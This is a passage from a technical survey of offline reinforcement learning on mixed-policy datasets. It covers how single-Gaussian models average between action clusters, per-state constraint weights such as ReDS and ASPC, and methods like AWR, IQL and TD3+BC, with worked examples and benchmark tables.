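| Source of the "data" actions | Actor always at 0 | Actor always at +0.8 |
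|---|---|---|
| The two real clusters | 0.080 | 0.074 |
| The fitted Gaussian, N(0, 0.65) | 0.038 | 0.090 |

When the samples come from the fitted Gaussian, the real action is more than twice as far from them as the empty middle is. Even samples that matched the data perfectly would help only a little, because the kernel is so wide that actions at −0.8 and +0.8 have a similarity of 0.85. The MMD therefore barely separates an actor in the gap from one that copies B.

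BEAR did well in Kumar and colleagues' own experiments. On data from a partly trained policy, the MMD penalty gave better results than a KL penalty for Hopper and Walker2d, although learning was sometimes faster with the KL penalty on HalfCheetah. Each of those datasets came from one policy, so the results are weak evidence about mixed data. Kumar and colleagues warn that methods that constrain the choice of action can be too conservative, especially with data from several policies. The constraint also may not work as intended. In the BRAC experiments, the weight on the penalty kept rising throughout training at BEAR's recommended threshold, which implies that the actor almost never satisfied the constraint.

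### Published examples of Gaussians that miss clusters

Yang and colleagues compared a Gaussian actor with a more flexible one that turns random noise into actions. They trained both with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network learns to distinguish the actor's actions from logged ones and the actor learns to make this harder. On a toy dataset with eight clusters, the Gaussian trained this way dropped some of the clusters, whereas one fitted by maximum likelihood would spread over all of them.

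The same thing happened on the smallest of D4RL's Maze2D tasks, where an action is a two-dimensional push on the ball. Yang and colleagues plotted the distribution of logged actions and found peaks in several directions. The trained Gaussian actor lost the upper-left and upper-right peaks, while the flexible actor kept every peak. The table gives average normalised scores over five training runs, with everything except the type of actor held fixed.

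| Dataset | Flexible actor | Gaussian actor |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, small | 50.8 | 24.0 |
| Maze2D, medium | 44.6 | −0.2 |
| Maze2D, large | 57.2 | 5.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 67.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 76.3 | 82.8 |

The Gaussian did much worse in all three mazes. Yang and colleagues suggest that in the smallest one the missing directions included short routes to the goal. This is plausible, but the plot doesn't establish it, because it seems to pool the actions from every state. The Gaussian may have failed at junctions where the log contains two directions, or it may simply have learnt the wrong direction in some parts of the maze. On the medium-expert datasets, which do mix two policies, the Gaussian sometimes did better and sometimes worse, and the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

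Chen, Zhu and Ji (2026), in *ISEP*, built an artificial example with a single state and two-dimensional actions. Rewards are high on two round islands of radius 1, centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), and low everywhere else. The log has 90% of its actions on the worse island and 10% on the better one. Their Gaussian actor stretches across the low-reward area between the islands. An unweighted maximum-likelihood fit would have its mean at (−1.6, −1.6), which is still on the worse island, but its standard deviation along the line joining the islands would be at least 1.7. Actors of this kind can look safe if one checks only the mean action, while many of their sampled actions miss both islands. (Chen, Zhu and Ji's training gives more weight to better actions, so their fit is somewhat different.)

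Both sets of examples concern actors, so they do not directly test a Gaussian behaviour model. However, the ISEP actor shows the same averaging because its training also maximises a log-likelihood.

### When a single Gaussian is good enough

A single Gaussian causes little error if the clusters overlap. If A and B have mean steering actions of −0.08 and +0.08, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the fit is N(0, 0.0164). Its density is about 8% too high at 0 and within 1% of the true density at the two policies' means. A more complicated model would be hard to justify for an error of this size.

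A single Gaussian can also be adequate if one policy supplies nearly all the actions at a state. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the mean is −0.78 and about 89% of the samples fall within 0.3 of A's mean, but B's 1% nearly doubles the standard deviation, from 0.10 to 0.19. The fit assigns almost no density to B's actions, which is acceptable only if the learner does not need them.

Finally, the action in the middle may be harmless. If one driver takes a clear road at 48 km/h and another at 52 km/h, each with very little variation, 50 km/h may hardly appear in the log, but it is safe, and the critic's interpolation will be roughly right. The distribution of actions alone can't show whether the middle is safe, because that depends on the environment.

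Yang and colleagues think one-peaked policies can be sufficient for D4RL's locomotion datasets because the policies that collected the data were one-peaked. This reasoning is incomplete for medium-expert and medium-replay, because two one-peaked policies can produce two clusters of actions in states they both visit. The reasoning holds if the policies rarely visit the same states, or if they take similar actions when they do.

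## Why does one constraint strength not suit every state?

Even with a perfect model of the behaviour policy, a single penalty weight, α, can be too strong at some states and too weak at others. *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with driving. Nearly everyone stops at a red light, but people merge onto a motorway in many different ways, some of them dangerous. A learner should copy the drivers closely at the light, but copy only the best of them when merging.

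### Corridors and rooms

To test this, Singh and colleagues built a maze on a 24 × 16 grid. The agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, and it gets a reward of 1 only for reaching the goal. In the narrow corridors, every logged action is towards the goal. In the wide rooms, about 80% of the logged actions are directly away from the exit, and the rest are split among the other four actions. If that split is equal, a policy that copies the data perfectly will move away from the exit about 16 times as often as towards it.

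Singh and colleagues tried two standard algorithms on this log. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) clones the logged actions but gives more weight to those with a high advantage. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the critic, lowering its values for actions that the actor takes more often than they appear in the log. Neither reached the goal at any constraint strength tested. With a strong constraint, the agent copied the poor behaviour in the rooms and got stuck there, while with a weak one it hit the walls in the corridors. Neighbouring cells in this maze have similar features, so the critic can easily value a move that hits a wall as if it were the same move in a nearby cell where it is safe. Their own method, ReDS, reached the goal in 80% of runs.

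The difficulty arises because different states share one weight, α. Singh and colleagues point out that if the problem had only one state, we could choose the α that suited it.

### Distribution and support constraints

A distribution constraint penalises the actor for departing from the behaviour policy's action probabilities. A support constraint, which BEAR was meant to impose, allows even rare actions if they are within the support of the logged data.

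In a room, the move towards the exit is worth 1 and makes up 5% of the logged actions, and all other moves are worth 0. In a corridor, 99.9% of the logged actions go forward, which is worth 1. The remaining 0.1% hit a wall, but the critic has wrongly given them a value of 3. If the penalty is the reverse KL with weight α, the best actor is

π(a|s) ∝ β(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α).

| α | Heads for the exit in the room | Hits the wall in the corridor |
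|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 91% | 97% |
| 0.40 | 39% | 13% |
| 0.87 | 14% | 1% |

α must be about 0.19 or less for the actor to head for the exit at least 90% of the time, but about 0.87 or more for it to keep collisions to 1%, so no single value meets both targets.

A support constraint can select the highest-valued action among those that make up at least 1% of the logged actions at a state. This selects the move toward the exit in the room and the forward move in the corridor. However, the 1% threshold is also a single number for the whole dataset, and it would fail if good moves in rooms were rarer than accidents in corridors. The constraint also relies on a good estimate of β, which a single Gaussian may not provide.

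### Differential concentrability

Singh and colleagues propose a measure of how unevenly an actor departs from the log, which they call differential concentrability:

C(π) = E[(√(D(s₁)/m(s₁)) − √(D(s₂)/m(s₂)))²].

The states s₁ and s₂ are drawn independently from the states that the actor π visits. D(s) is the divergence between π and β at state s, and m(s) is the fraction of logged steps in that state. Dividing by m(s) gives divergence more weight in states with less data. Because the formula averages the squared difference between two independent draws, C(π) is twice the variance of √(D/m) across the states that π visits.

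For CQL, the divergence D is the average of π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1 over the actor's actions. If the actor always takes one action, D is 1/β(a|s) − 1. Suppose a maze has 200 equally common cells, half of them in rooms, and the actor always heads for the exit. In the corridors the log always contains the actor's action, so D is 0. In the rooms that action has a 5% share, so D is 1/0.05 − 1 = 19, which gives C = 1,900. If the action had a 5% share in every cell, the actor would depart from the log much more overall, but C would be 0 because the departure would be equal everywhere. C would also be 0 if the log contained uniformly random actions in every cell.

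C(π) depends on the actor as well as the dataset, so the same dataset can give different values for different actors. C(π) can also be large when D is the same everywhere, if the dataset covers some states much better than others.

### A limit on safe improvement

The measure appears in a theorem about how much a distribution constraint can safely improve on the behaviour policy. Suppose we want high confidence that the learned policy's return will be at most ζ below that of the behaviour policy. Then, even with the best possible choice of α,

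improvement ≤ max over α of h(α)/(1 − γ)²,

where α must satisfy

c√(C(π)/N)/(1 − γ)² − αE[D]/(1 − γ) ≤ ζ.

N is the number of logged steps, c depends on the confidence level and the numbers of states and actions, and h falls as α rises. The first term of the condition is the possible loss from limited data. The second is the smallest gain, estimated from the data, that would justify the actor's penalty. When C is large, only a large α meets the condition, and a large α keeps the actor so close to the log that it can improve very little.

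The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and bounded rewards. It covers only values of α that come with the safety guarantee, so an actor with a smaller α could still do well in practice.

The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the square of the average of √(D/m) is at least C(π). In the 200-cell maze above, the squared average is only 950, while C is 1,900. If the actor departed from the log in only one cell in a hundred, C would be 198 times the squared average, so a constant factor would not fix the proof. The theorem is better read as a statement of the intuition, and the main evidence for it comes from the experiments.

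### How ReDS changes CQL

CQL adds a regulariser to the critic's usual loss:

α(E[Q(s,a)] with a from π − E[Q(s,a)] with a from the log).

Minimising this lowers the values of the actor's actions and raises those of the logged ones. In the simplest case, with a separate table entry for each state and action, one round of training gives

Q(s,a) = target − α[π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1].

CQL leaves an action's value unchanged only if the actor takes it exactly as often as it appears in the log. In the maze's rooms, CQL therefore raises the value of moving away from the exit as soon as the actor makes that move less often than it appears in the log.

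ReDS, short for "reweighting distribution constraints to support", adds a distribution ρ(a|s) of actions that are common in the log but poor. To train it, Singh and colleagues maximise the log-likelihood of the logged actions, each weighted by exp(−A(s,a)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly the weights depend on the advantage. This is AWR with the sign of the advantage reversed. The critic's regulariser then lowers values under an equal mixture of π and ρ, instead of under π alone. We can rewrite the result as

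Q(s,a) = target − (α/2)[π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1] − (α/2)[ρ(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1].

The middle term is ordinary CQL at half strength. The last term lowers the values of poor actions and raises those of good ones. If the log contains only one action at a state, ρ must match β there, so the last term is zero and an ordinary distribution constraint remains. An action with no support still incurs an unlimited penalty, because β is in the denominator.

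A short calculation shows how close this comes to a support constraint. Suppose good actions have a share p of the log at some state, the actor takes only good actions, and ρ contains only poor ones. CQL then shifts the values by α/p in favour of the poor actions. ReDS shifts them by

(α/2)[1/p − 1/(1 − p)].

If p is one half, as in the two-policy example when one side is better, the shift is zero, and the actor can settle on the better cluster without penalty, as it could under a support constraint. If p is 0.05, as in the maze's rooms, the shift falls only from 20α to about 9.5α, and halving CQL's strength would by itself reduce it to 10α. However, the last term also helps early in training, when the actor still copies the log. CQL leaves the values alone at that stage, but ReDS already raises the good action by about 0.5α relative to the others.

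Singh and colleagues could instead have raised values under a reweighted behaviour policy, but they decided against it because errors in estimating that policy could cause severe overestimation. Errors in ρ are less dangerous. For example, a single Gaussian ρ that covered the gap between two clusters would lower the critic's values there, which would do little harm.

### Tests of ReDS

For a harder test, Singh and colleagues modified D4RL's antmaze tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. For the "noisy" datasets, they added random noise to the original controller's actions, with more noise in some parts of the maze than others. For the "biased" datasets, they also pushed the actions in a direction that changes with location.

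They measured heteroskedasticity as the standard deviation of D across logged states, using a policy trained with CQL. This measure leaves out m(s), which is hard to estimate in continuous spaces. The standard deviation was 18 for the noisy data and 9 for the biased data, compared with 2 for D4RL's original antmaze datasets. They also built tasks in which a simulated robot arm grasps objects reliably but often puts them in the wrong place.

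| Dataset | Standard deviation of D | CQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin sorting, easy | 7.9 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Antmaze medium-biased | 9 | 73 | 74 |
| Antmaze large-biased | 9 | 50 | 45 |
| Antmaze medium-noisy | 18 | 55 | 73 |
| Antmaze large-noisy | 18 | 42 | 53 |
| Pick and place | 48.7 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Bin sorting, hard | 59.6 | 6.1 | 23.1 |

ReDS helped where the divergence varied most and made little difference or did worse elsewhere, as the theory would suggest. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which trains its critic only on logged actions, scored 44 on medium-noisy and between 39 and 48 on the other three antmaze datasets, while BEAR scored 0 on all four. ReDS also beat CQL in aggregate on ten Atari games with data from two or five policies.

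The antmaze scores are averages over only three training runs. For every method, Singh and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint by testing it in the environment, which a real offline user couldn't do. All the algorithms kept their settings from the original D4RL tasks, so part of ReDS's advantage over CQL on antmaze may come from its halved penalty. The halved penalty can't explain ReDS's advantage in the grid maze, where CQL failed at every strength.

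Results on D4RL's locomotion tasks also suggest that something besides heteroskedasticity contributes to ReDS's gains. Singh and colleagues describe these datasets as not heteroskedastic and expected ReDS to make little difference. They argue that SAC, which trained the policies, keeps the randomness of actions about equal between states. Yet ReDS scored a total of 550.3 over six medium-replay and medium-expert datasets, compared with 523.5 for CQL, and improved on five of the six. However, the spread of actions also depends on where the policies overlap, as in the two-policy example, and they report D4RL spreads only for antmaze.

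### Setting the weight from the variance

A more direct approach is to give each state its own weight. Cai and colleagues fit a Gaussian to the logged actions at each state and use only its variance, σ²(s). The weight on the cloning part of the actor's objective is

λ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp[ζ₁ log σ²(s) − ζ₂]).

(Here ζ₁ and ζ₂ are constants unrelated to the safety level ζ above.) The weight is low where the variance is high, because high variance is taken to mean that the log contains evidence about many different actions. Where the variance is low, the actor has to stay close to the data.

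This reasoning fails when the variance comes from two narrow clusters that are far apart. The table compares the two-policy example with one of its policies alone and with uniformly random actions. Entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread, is in nats.

| Logged actions at the state | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy B only | 0.01 | −0.88 |
| Policies A and B equally | 0.65 | −0.19 |
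| Uniform between −1 and +1 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

The two clusters have almost twice the variance of uniformly random actions, even though the middle half of the range is practically empty. The rule would therefore give the actor more freedom here than in states where the log covers the whole range. Entropy ranks the three cases correctly, but estimating it requires a model that can represent both clusters. Cai and colleagues designed their regulariser to keep the actor out of such gaps, but λ(s) multiplies the whole regulariser, so this protection weakens where the clusters are furthest apart.

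There is also a problem with the constants. Cai and colleagues give ζ₁ = 10 and ζ₂ = 5, which makes the formula

λ(s) = 1 / (1 + 0.0067 × (σ²)¹⁰).

If actions lie between −1 and +1, their variance is at most 1, so λ(s) can't fall below 0.993. In the two-policy example it is 0.9999. As printed, the formula gives nearly the same weight to every state, so neither the intended benefit nor the trap would be noticeable.

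Yet Cai and colleagues plotted the weights for HalfCheetah and reported that random data had lower weights than expert data, as intended. Their code may compute something different from the printed formula. If it added up the variances of HalfCheetah's six joints, for example, uniformly random actions would have a total variance of 2 and a weight of 0.13. The calculation is worth checking in their released code before reusing the weight or drawing conclusions from it.

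### Learning a weight for each state

*Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) uses a neural network to set CQL's coefficient at each state. The coefficient falls when the actor's probability for the logged actions is above a threshold and rises when it is below. The threshold depends on the actor's distribution at that state, and another parameter controls how far the actor may move from the logged actions.

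This rule avoids using variance as a stand-in for coverage, but it could still fail when the logged actions form two clusters. If a one-peaked actor settles on policy B's cluster, it gives almost no probability to policy A's actions. If the rule is applied to every logged action, it would then raise the coefficient and pull the actor back towards A, even if B's actions were better.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Soft Behavior Regularization* (2021) weights each state by how often the learned policy visits it relative to how often it appears in the log. This weight reflects how familiar the state is, not how varied the logged actions are there.

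### Changing one weight during training

Another group of methods keeps one weight for all states but adjusts it during training. In early experiments in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a fixed weight α did slightly but consistently better than one adjusted to keep the divergence below a threshold, even after both were tuned.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had more success. They start from TD3+BC, whose actor maximises

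w × Q(s, π(s)) / average |Q| − (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the logged action. A larger w means a weaker constraint, and the usual value is 2.5. Their method, ASPC, learns w in three steps:

1. It updates the actor once with the current w.
2. It evaluates the updated actor on the same objective, with added penalties for sudden changes in the critic's average value or in the cloning error.
3. It differentiates through the actor's update to find how w affected the result, and adjusts w accordingly.

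With one set of hyperparameters for 39 D4RL datasets, w settled near 0.1 on tasks with a simulated hand, where the data come from a narrow range of expert behaviour, and rose above 10 in the mazes, so the best strengths for different datasets can differ by a factor of 100. Tan and colleagues also ran TD3+BC with fixed weights and the same improved critic to test whether the changes in w during training mattered.

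| Weight on the critic's value | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2.5 | 57.0 |
| Fixed at ASPC's final value | 71.8 |
| Moved steadily from 2.5 to that value | 66.7 |
| Adjusted by ASPC | 77.9 |

Most of the gain came from finding a better weight for each dataset, but adjusting it during training added another six points. At any one moment, though, w is the same for every state, whether in a corridor or a room. This may be why ASPC averaged 74.5 on antmaze while wPC, a competing method that weights samples individually, averaged 78.7. ASPC did better than wPC in each of the other three groups of tasks. The antmaze difference is weak evidence because there were only four training runs per dataset and results varied widely between them.

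### Changing the shape of the penalty

*General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets* (Wang, Forbes and colleagues, 2026) makes the penalty depend on the ratio between how often the learned policy takes an action in a state and how often that action appears there in the log. An f-divergence, such as KL divergence, applies a convex function f to this ratio and averages the result over the log. The paper's version joins two functions at a threshold, with separate coefficients for ratios above and below it, so it can penalise taking a logged action too often differently from taking it too rarely.

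The algorithm estimates the coefficients from each batch. It fits a behaviour-cloning policy and compares the probabilities that this policy gives to the logged actions with the exponentials of their estimated advantages. If c is the cosine similarity between these two lists, the coefficient is 1/c above the threshold and 1/(1 − c) below it. When the actions with high advantages are also the common ones, c is close to 1, so the penalty is relatively weak for taking logged actions more often and strong for taking them less often. The coefficients are the same for all states in a batch, but the penalty still varies between states because the ratio does too.

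Wang and colleagues tested this on data from 2, 4 or 10 deterministic policies of differing skill, and on some existing D4RL data from the simulated hand. Replacing the standard divergence in the OptiDICE algorithm raised the average score on 17 of 22 datasets.

| Dataset | OptiDICE | With the flexible divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2 policies | 45.2 | 40.8 |
| Hopper, 4 policies | 77.9 | 99.0 |
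| Hopper, 10 policies | 89.9 | 94.5 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 policies | 13.4 | 40.1 |
| HalfCheetah, 4 policies | 15.9 | 47.0 |
| HalfCheetah, 10 policies | 80.5 | 79.4 |

Wang and colleagues compared IQL with a similar algorithm that used their divergence and found mostly small gains over IQL. More policies in the log did not consistently make learning harder. OptiDICE, for example, did best on both robots with ten policies and worst with two.

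The user must also choose which two functions the method joins. On the four-policy Hopper data, different pairs gave OptiDICE scores between 72.3 and 100.6, and the best pair varied with the robot and the algorithm. Choosing a pair offline is as hard as choosing α.

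## Can a policy be trained without estimating the behaviour policy?

Several widely used algorithms never fit a behaviour model, so they avoid the errors that fitting one could introduce. They treat the logged actions as samples from the behaviour policy β and train the actor on them directly. If the actor is a single Gaussian, however, training can still place its mean between two clusters of actions.

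### Advantage-weighted regression

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), one of the two baselines in Singh and colleagues' maze, is behaviour cloning with larger weights for high-advantage actions. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derived the weights from a constrained problem:

maximise E[A(s,a)], with a from π, subject to KL(π || β) ≤ ε.

The derivation has four steps.

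1. A multiplier λ turns the limit into a penalty, so the objective becomes E[A(s,a)] − λKL(π || β).
2. At the optimum, A(s,a) − λ log[π(a|s)/β(a|s)] has the same value for every action at a state. Solving for π gives π*(a|s) = β(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/λ) / Z(s), where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. A neural network can't usually represent π* exactly, so training minimises KL(π* || π), where π is now the network. This amounts to maximising the average of log π(a|s) over actions from π*.
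4. Since π* is a reweighted version of β, a weighted average over logged actions can replace the average over π*.

The final objective is

maximise E[exp(A(s,a)/λ) log π(a|s)], with s and a from the log.

β has disappeared from the formula, and the algorithm needs only samples from it. The constant λ is called the temperature (it is unrelated to Cai and colleagues' weight λ(s)). A high temperature gives nearly equal weights and therefore ordinary cloning, while a low one concentrates the weight on the best logged actions.

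The method's constraint is a reverse KL divergence, but step 3 fits the policy with a forward KL. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) points out that using the reverse KL in step 3 would lead back to explicit penalties, which require the density of a fitted behaviour model.

The final objective also leaves out Z(s), as *Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Furuta, Kozuno et al., 2021) notes. Leaving it out would make no difference if the actor could fit every state separately, but with a shared network, states where the advantages vary widely get more weight. If half the actions at a state have an advantage of 0.5 and half have −0.5, then at λ = 0.2 the state's average weight is 6.1, compared with 1 for a state where all actions are equally good.

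Peng and colleagues extended the derivation to data from several policies. Their β is the combined behaviour policy defined earlier, and a single value network estimates the policies' average return at each state. But the returns the method uses to calculate advantages depend partly on what the logged policy did next. If steering left and steering right are equally good but policy B drives better afterwards, B's steering actions get larger weights.

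### Why AWAC avoids a behaviour model

Nair and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could learn from a log and then keep improving with new experience, which is called online fine-tuning. They tested existing methods on HalfCheetah with a log of 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker trajectories from a policy cloned from those demonstrations. BEAR did well offline but improved very slowly once it began collecting data. The log-likelihood of the behaviour models that such methods rely on also fell during fine-tuning, and Nair and colleagues suggest that the poor fit made the constraint too conservative. Loosening BEAR's constraint didn't solve the problem, because its performance then dropped at the start of fine-tuning, as SAC's did.

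This evidence is about fine-tuning, where the behaviour model has to keep fitting a changing mixture of old and new data. It doesn't cover purely offline training, where the model is fitted once to a fixed log. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the decline came from separate clusters of actions and how much from the changing data.

Advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC) keeps AWR's actor update but estimates advantages with a bootstrapped critic. The tests used tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand, with 25 human demonstrations and 500 trajectories from a cloned policy. AWAC learned to rotate a pen in 120,000 further steps, about 20 minutes of experience. ABM, a related method that does fit a behaviour model, made some progress on these tasks but did much worse than AWAC.

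AWAC's critic still uses the actor's next action in its target, so if the actor outputs an action in the gap between two clusters, the target includes the critic's estimate for that action.

### A Gaussian actor can still average

Suppose that in the two-policy example, B's actions have an advantage of 1 and A's have an advantage of 0. (True advantages would average zero, but only the difference matters within one state.) The weights are then exp(1/λ) for B and 1 for A. A Gaussian fitted by weighted maximum likelihood has the weighted mean of the logged actions, which is

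0.8 tanh(1/(2λ)).

The table compares this Gaussian with the ideal policy π*, which always has two clusters.

| λ | B's share of π* | Mean of the Gaussian | Standard deviation | Samples between −0.5 and +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.37 | 0.72 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.61 | 0.53 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.79 | 0.16 | 4% |

At λ = 1, the mean is in the gap, and about the same share of samples falls there as in the unweighted fit. At λ = 0.2, the Gaussian is close to B's cluster. But if the two sides are equally good, the weights are equal and the mean is 0 at every temperature. As shown earlier, untried actions in the middle are also most dangerous in this case.

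*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) uses AWR partly to keep actions inside the convex hull of the dataset's actions, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. This gives little protection when the dataset mixes several policies, because the hull of two clusters of actions includes the gap between them.

Hu (2025), in *CAWR*, proves a general bound on this averaging for a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation. If a share p of the logged actions is poor, the distance between the fitted mean and the mean fitted to the good actions alone is at most

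p × E[w × distance of a poor action from the good mean] / E[w],

where w is the weight and the expectation in the numerator runs over poor actions. In the two-policy example at λ = 1, the bound is 0.43, exactly the distance from 0.8 to 0.37.

The distance appears in the bound because, under squared error, actions further from the mean have more influence on it. Hu therefore tried losses that give distant actions less influence. With absolute error, the best single action is the weighted median, which in the example is about 0.75 at λ = 1. But with equal weights, absolute error is almost the same anywhere in the gap, so it does little to move the actor out.

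The results on mixed data are less encouraging. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, Hu's version scored 59.1 with absolute error and 62.6 with squared error, and on Walker2d medium-expert the two were almost equal. Sampling high-advantage actions more often raised the HalfCheetah score with squared error from 62.6 to 92.6. Since the same exponential of the advantage sets both the sampling probabilities and the weights, this is roughly equivalent to halving the temperature. The scores are the highest reached during training, which an offline user couldn't identify.

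### The cost of a low temperature

Lowering λ moves the actor towards the better cluster, but fewer logged actions then influence training. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². If the advantages are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the effective share of the data is exp(−σ²/λ²). With σ = 1 and a million logged steps, the effective sample size is about 368,000 at λ = 1, 18,000 at λ = 0.5 and 123 at λ = 1/3.

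Implementations usually cap the weights to prevent a few actions from dominating. With a cap of 100, all actions with an advantage above 4.6λ get the same weight, so the better ones among them no longer count for more in training. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) reports that weighted regression produces gradients of very uneven size within a batch.

Errors in the critic also matter more at low temperatures. Overestimating an advantage by 0.5 multiplies the action's weight by 1.6 at λ = 1 and by 12 at λ = 0.2. In the two-policy example, an error of 1 in A's favour would make the weights equal and move the mean back to the middle. A larger error would move the actor to A's cluster, which is worse than B's but still contains logged actions.

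### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) goes further by keeping the actor out of the critic's training altogether. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train two networks. V(s) estimates the value of the best logged actions at s, and Q(s,a) learns from the target

r + γV(s').

This target requires no action at s'. To train V, they compare it with Q(s,a) for logged actions and minimise the expectile loss:

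L(u) = τu² if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)u² if u < 0, with u = Q(s,a) − V(s).

At τ = 0.5, this loss is ordinary squared error, apart from a constant factor, and V is the average value of the logged actions. At τ = 0.9, the loss penalises an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so V moves towards the higher values. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest value among actions with support in the log. The critic's training never evaluates an unlogged action, so errors in the values of those actions can't enter the targets.

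If the expectile loss were applied directly to r + γQ(s', a'), where a' is the next action in the dataset, a high target might reflect a lucky transition instead of a good action. Training V on Q(s, a) avoids this because Q has already averaged over the possible next states.

If B's actions are worth 1 and A's are worth 0, and a share p of the actions come from B, then

V = τp / [τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p)].

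If B supplies half of the actions, V equals τ. If B supplies only 10%, V is 0.5 at τ = 0.9 and 0.92 at τ = 0.99. The same τ therefore gives a less optimistic V at states where good actions are rare. A larger τ would correct this, but Kostrikov and colleagues note that it makes training harder.

"Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning" illustrates the benefit of IQL with a small U-shaped maze and a log of one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. A critic that estimated the value of the logged behaviour produced values that faded quickly with distance from the goal, and the resulting policy was poor. With the expectile τ set to 0.95, IQL's values were close to optimal.

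A separate step, called policy extraction, derives the policy, or actor, from the trained critic. IQL uses AWR for this step with a Gaussian actor, so the actor can still produce actions in the gap between two clusters. These actions can't corrupt the critic, but the actor will take them when deployed.

*IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that the policy implied by IQL's critic can itself have several modes. Setting the derivative of the expectile loss to zero shows that V(s) is the average of Q under this policy, which gives logged actions a relative weight of τ if their Q-value is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below. In the two-policy example at τ = 0.9, the implied policy takes B's actions 90% of the time and A's 10%, so a single Gaussian fits it poorly.

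IQL's Gaussian also uses the same standard deviation in every state, although the spread of actions in mixed logs can differ greatly from one state to another. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that this choice reduced IQL's total return by 14.6%.

### TD3+BC and the pull towards the mean

TD3+BC, the starting point for Tan and colleagues' adaptive method, trains its actor with the critic's gradient. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a squared-error cloning term to an existing online algorithm, TD3. The actor is deterministic, and its objective, as given earlier, is

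w × Q(s, π(s)) / average |Q| − (π(s) − a)².

The cloning term compares the actor's output directly with the logged action, so it doesn't need a model of the behaviour policy. Fujimoto and Gu also normalised the state features. The cloning term and the normalisation were the only changes to TD3, and training took 39 minutes, compared with just over four hours for CQL.

The cloning term is a squared-error loss, so it pulls the actor towards the mean of the logged actions, which is 0 in the two-policy example.

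The pull is also equally strong at every state. A distance of 0.3 between the actor's action and the mean adds 0.09 to the loss, whether the logged actions lie within 0.1 of each other or cover the whole range. A Gaussian log-likelihood with a fitted variance would penalise the same distance more heavily where the actions are tightly clustered.

Whether the actor leaves the gap depends on the critic. Suppose its values form two equal hills at −0.8 and +0.8 with a smooth dip between them:

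Q(s,a) / average |Q| = constant + d[1 − (a²/0.64 − 1)²].

Here d is the depth of the dip as a fraction of the average |Q|. With the usual w = 2.5, the actor stays in the middle, at 0, if d is below 0.128. At d = 0.2 it settles about 0.48 from the middle, which is still in the gap. At d = 0.5 it settles about 0.69 from the middle, close to one of the clusters. The starting point determines which side it ends up on.

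An actor that follows the critic's gradient can thus settle on one of two equally good clusters, which AWR with a Gaussian can't do at any temperature. But this works only if the critic estimates lower values in the gap between them, where it has no data. If it overestimates values there, its gradient and the cloning term will both push the actor into the gap.

Such an error is more serious in TD3+BC than in an algorithm that trains the critic separately from the actor. TD3+BC uses the actor's actions in the critic's targets, so an overestimate can spread to earlier states. An actor that uses the gradient of a critic trained by IQL may also choose a bad action, but that action doesn't change the critic.

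### Results on mixed datasets

Kostrikov and colleagues compared these methods on D4RL. The table gives each method's scores on the medium-expert and medium-replay datasets and its total across six antmaze datasets.

| Dataset | Cloning | AWAC | TD3+BC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 55.2 | 42.8 | 90.7 | 86.7 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 52.5 | 55.8 | 98.0 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 107.5 | 74.5 | 110.1 | 109.6 |
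| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 36.6 | 40.5 | 44.6 | 44.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 18.1 | 37.2 | 60.9 | 94.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 26.0 | 27.0 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| Antmaze, total of six | 100.2 | 107.7 | 163.8 | 378.0 |

AWAC and IQL train their actors with the same kind of weighted regression, so IQL's better results on every row must come from differences in the critics or in settings such as the temperature. TD3+BC is pulled towards the mean, but it had the highest score of the four on all three medium-expert datasets, so averaging between clusters can't have done much harm there.

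The order reverses on the antmaze tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues argue that these tasks are hard because the data lacks near-optimal trajectories, so an algorithm must combine parts of several poor ones. The scores don't show whether separate clusters of actions also contributed.

### Comparing ways of extracting a policy

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, separated the effect of the critic from that of policy extraction. They trained the critic first, then extracted policies from the same critic in three ways:

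- AWR, as in IQL.
- DDPG+BC, which maximises E[Q(s, μ(s)) + α log π(a|s)], where μ(s) is the actor's mean action and a is the logged action.
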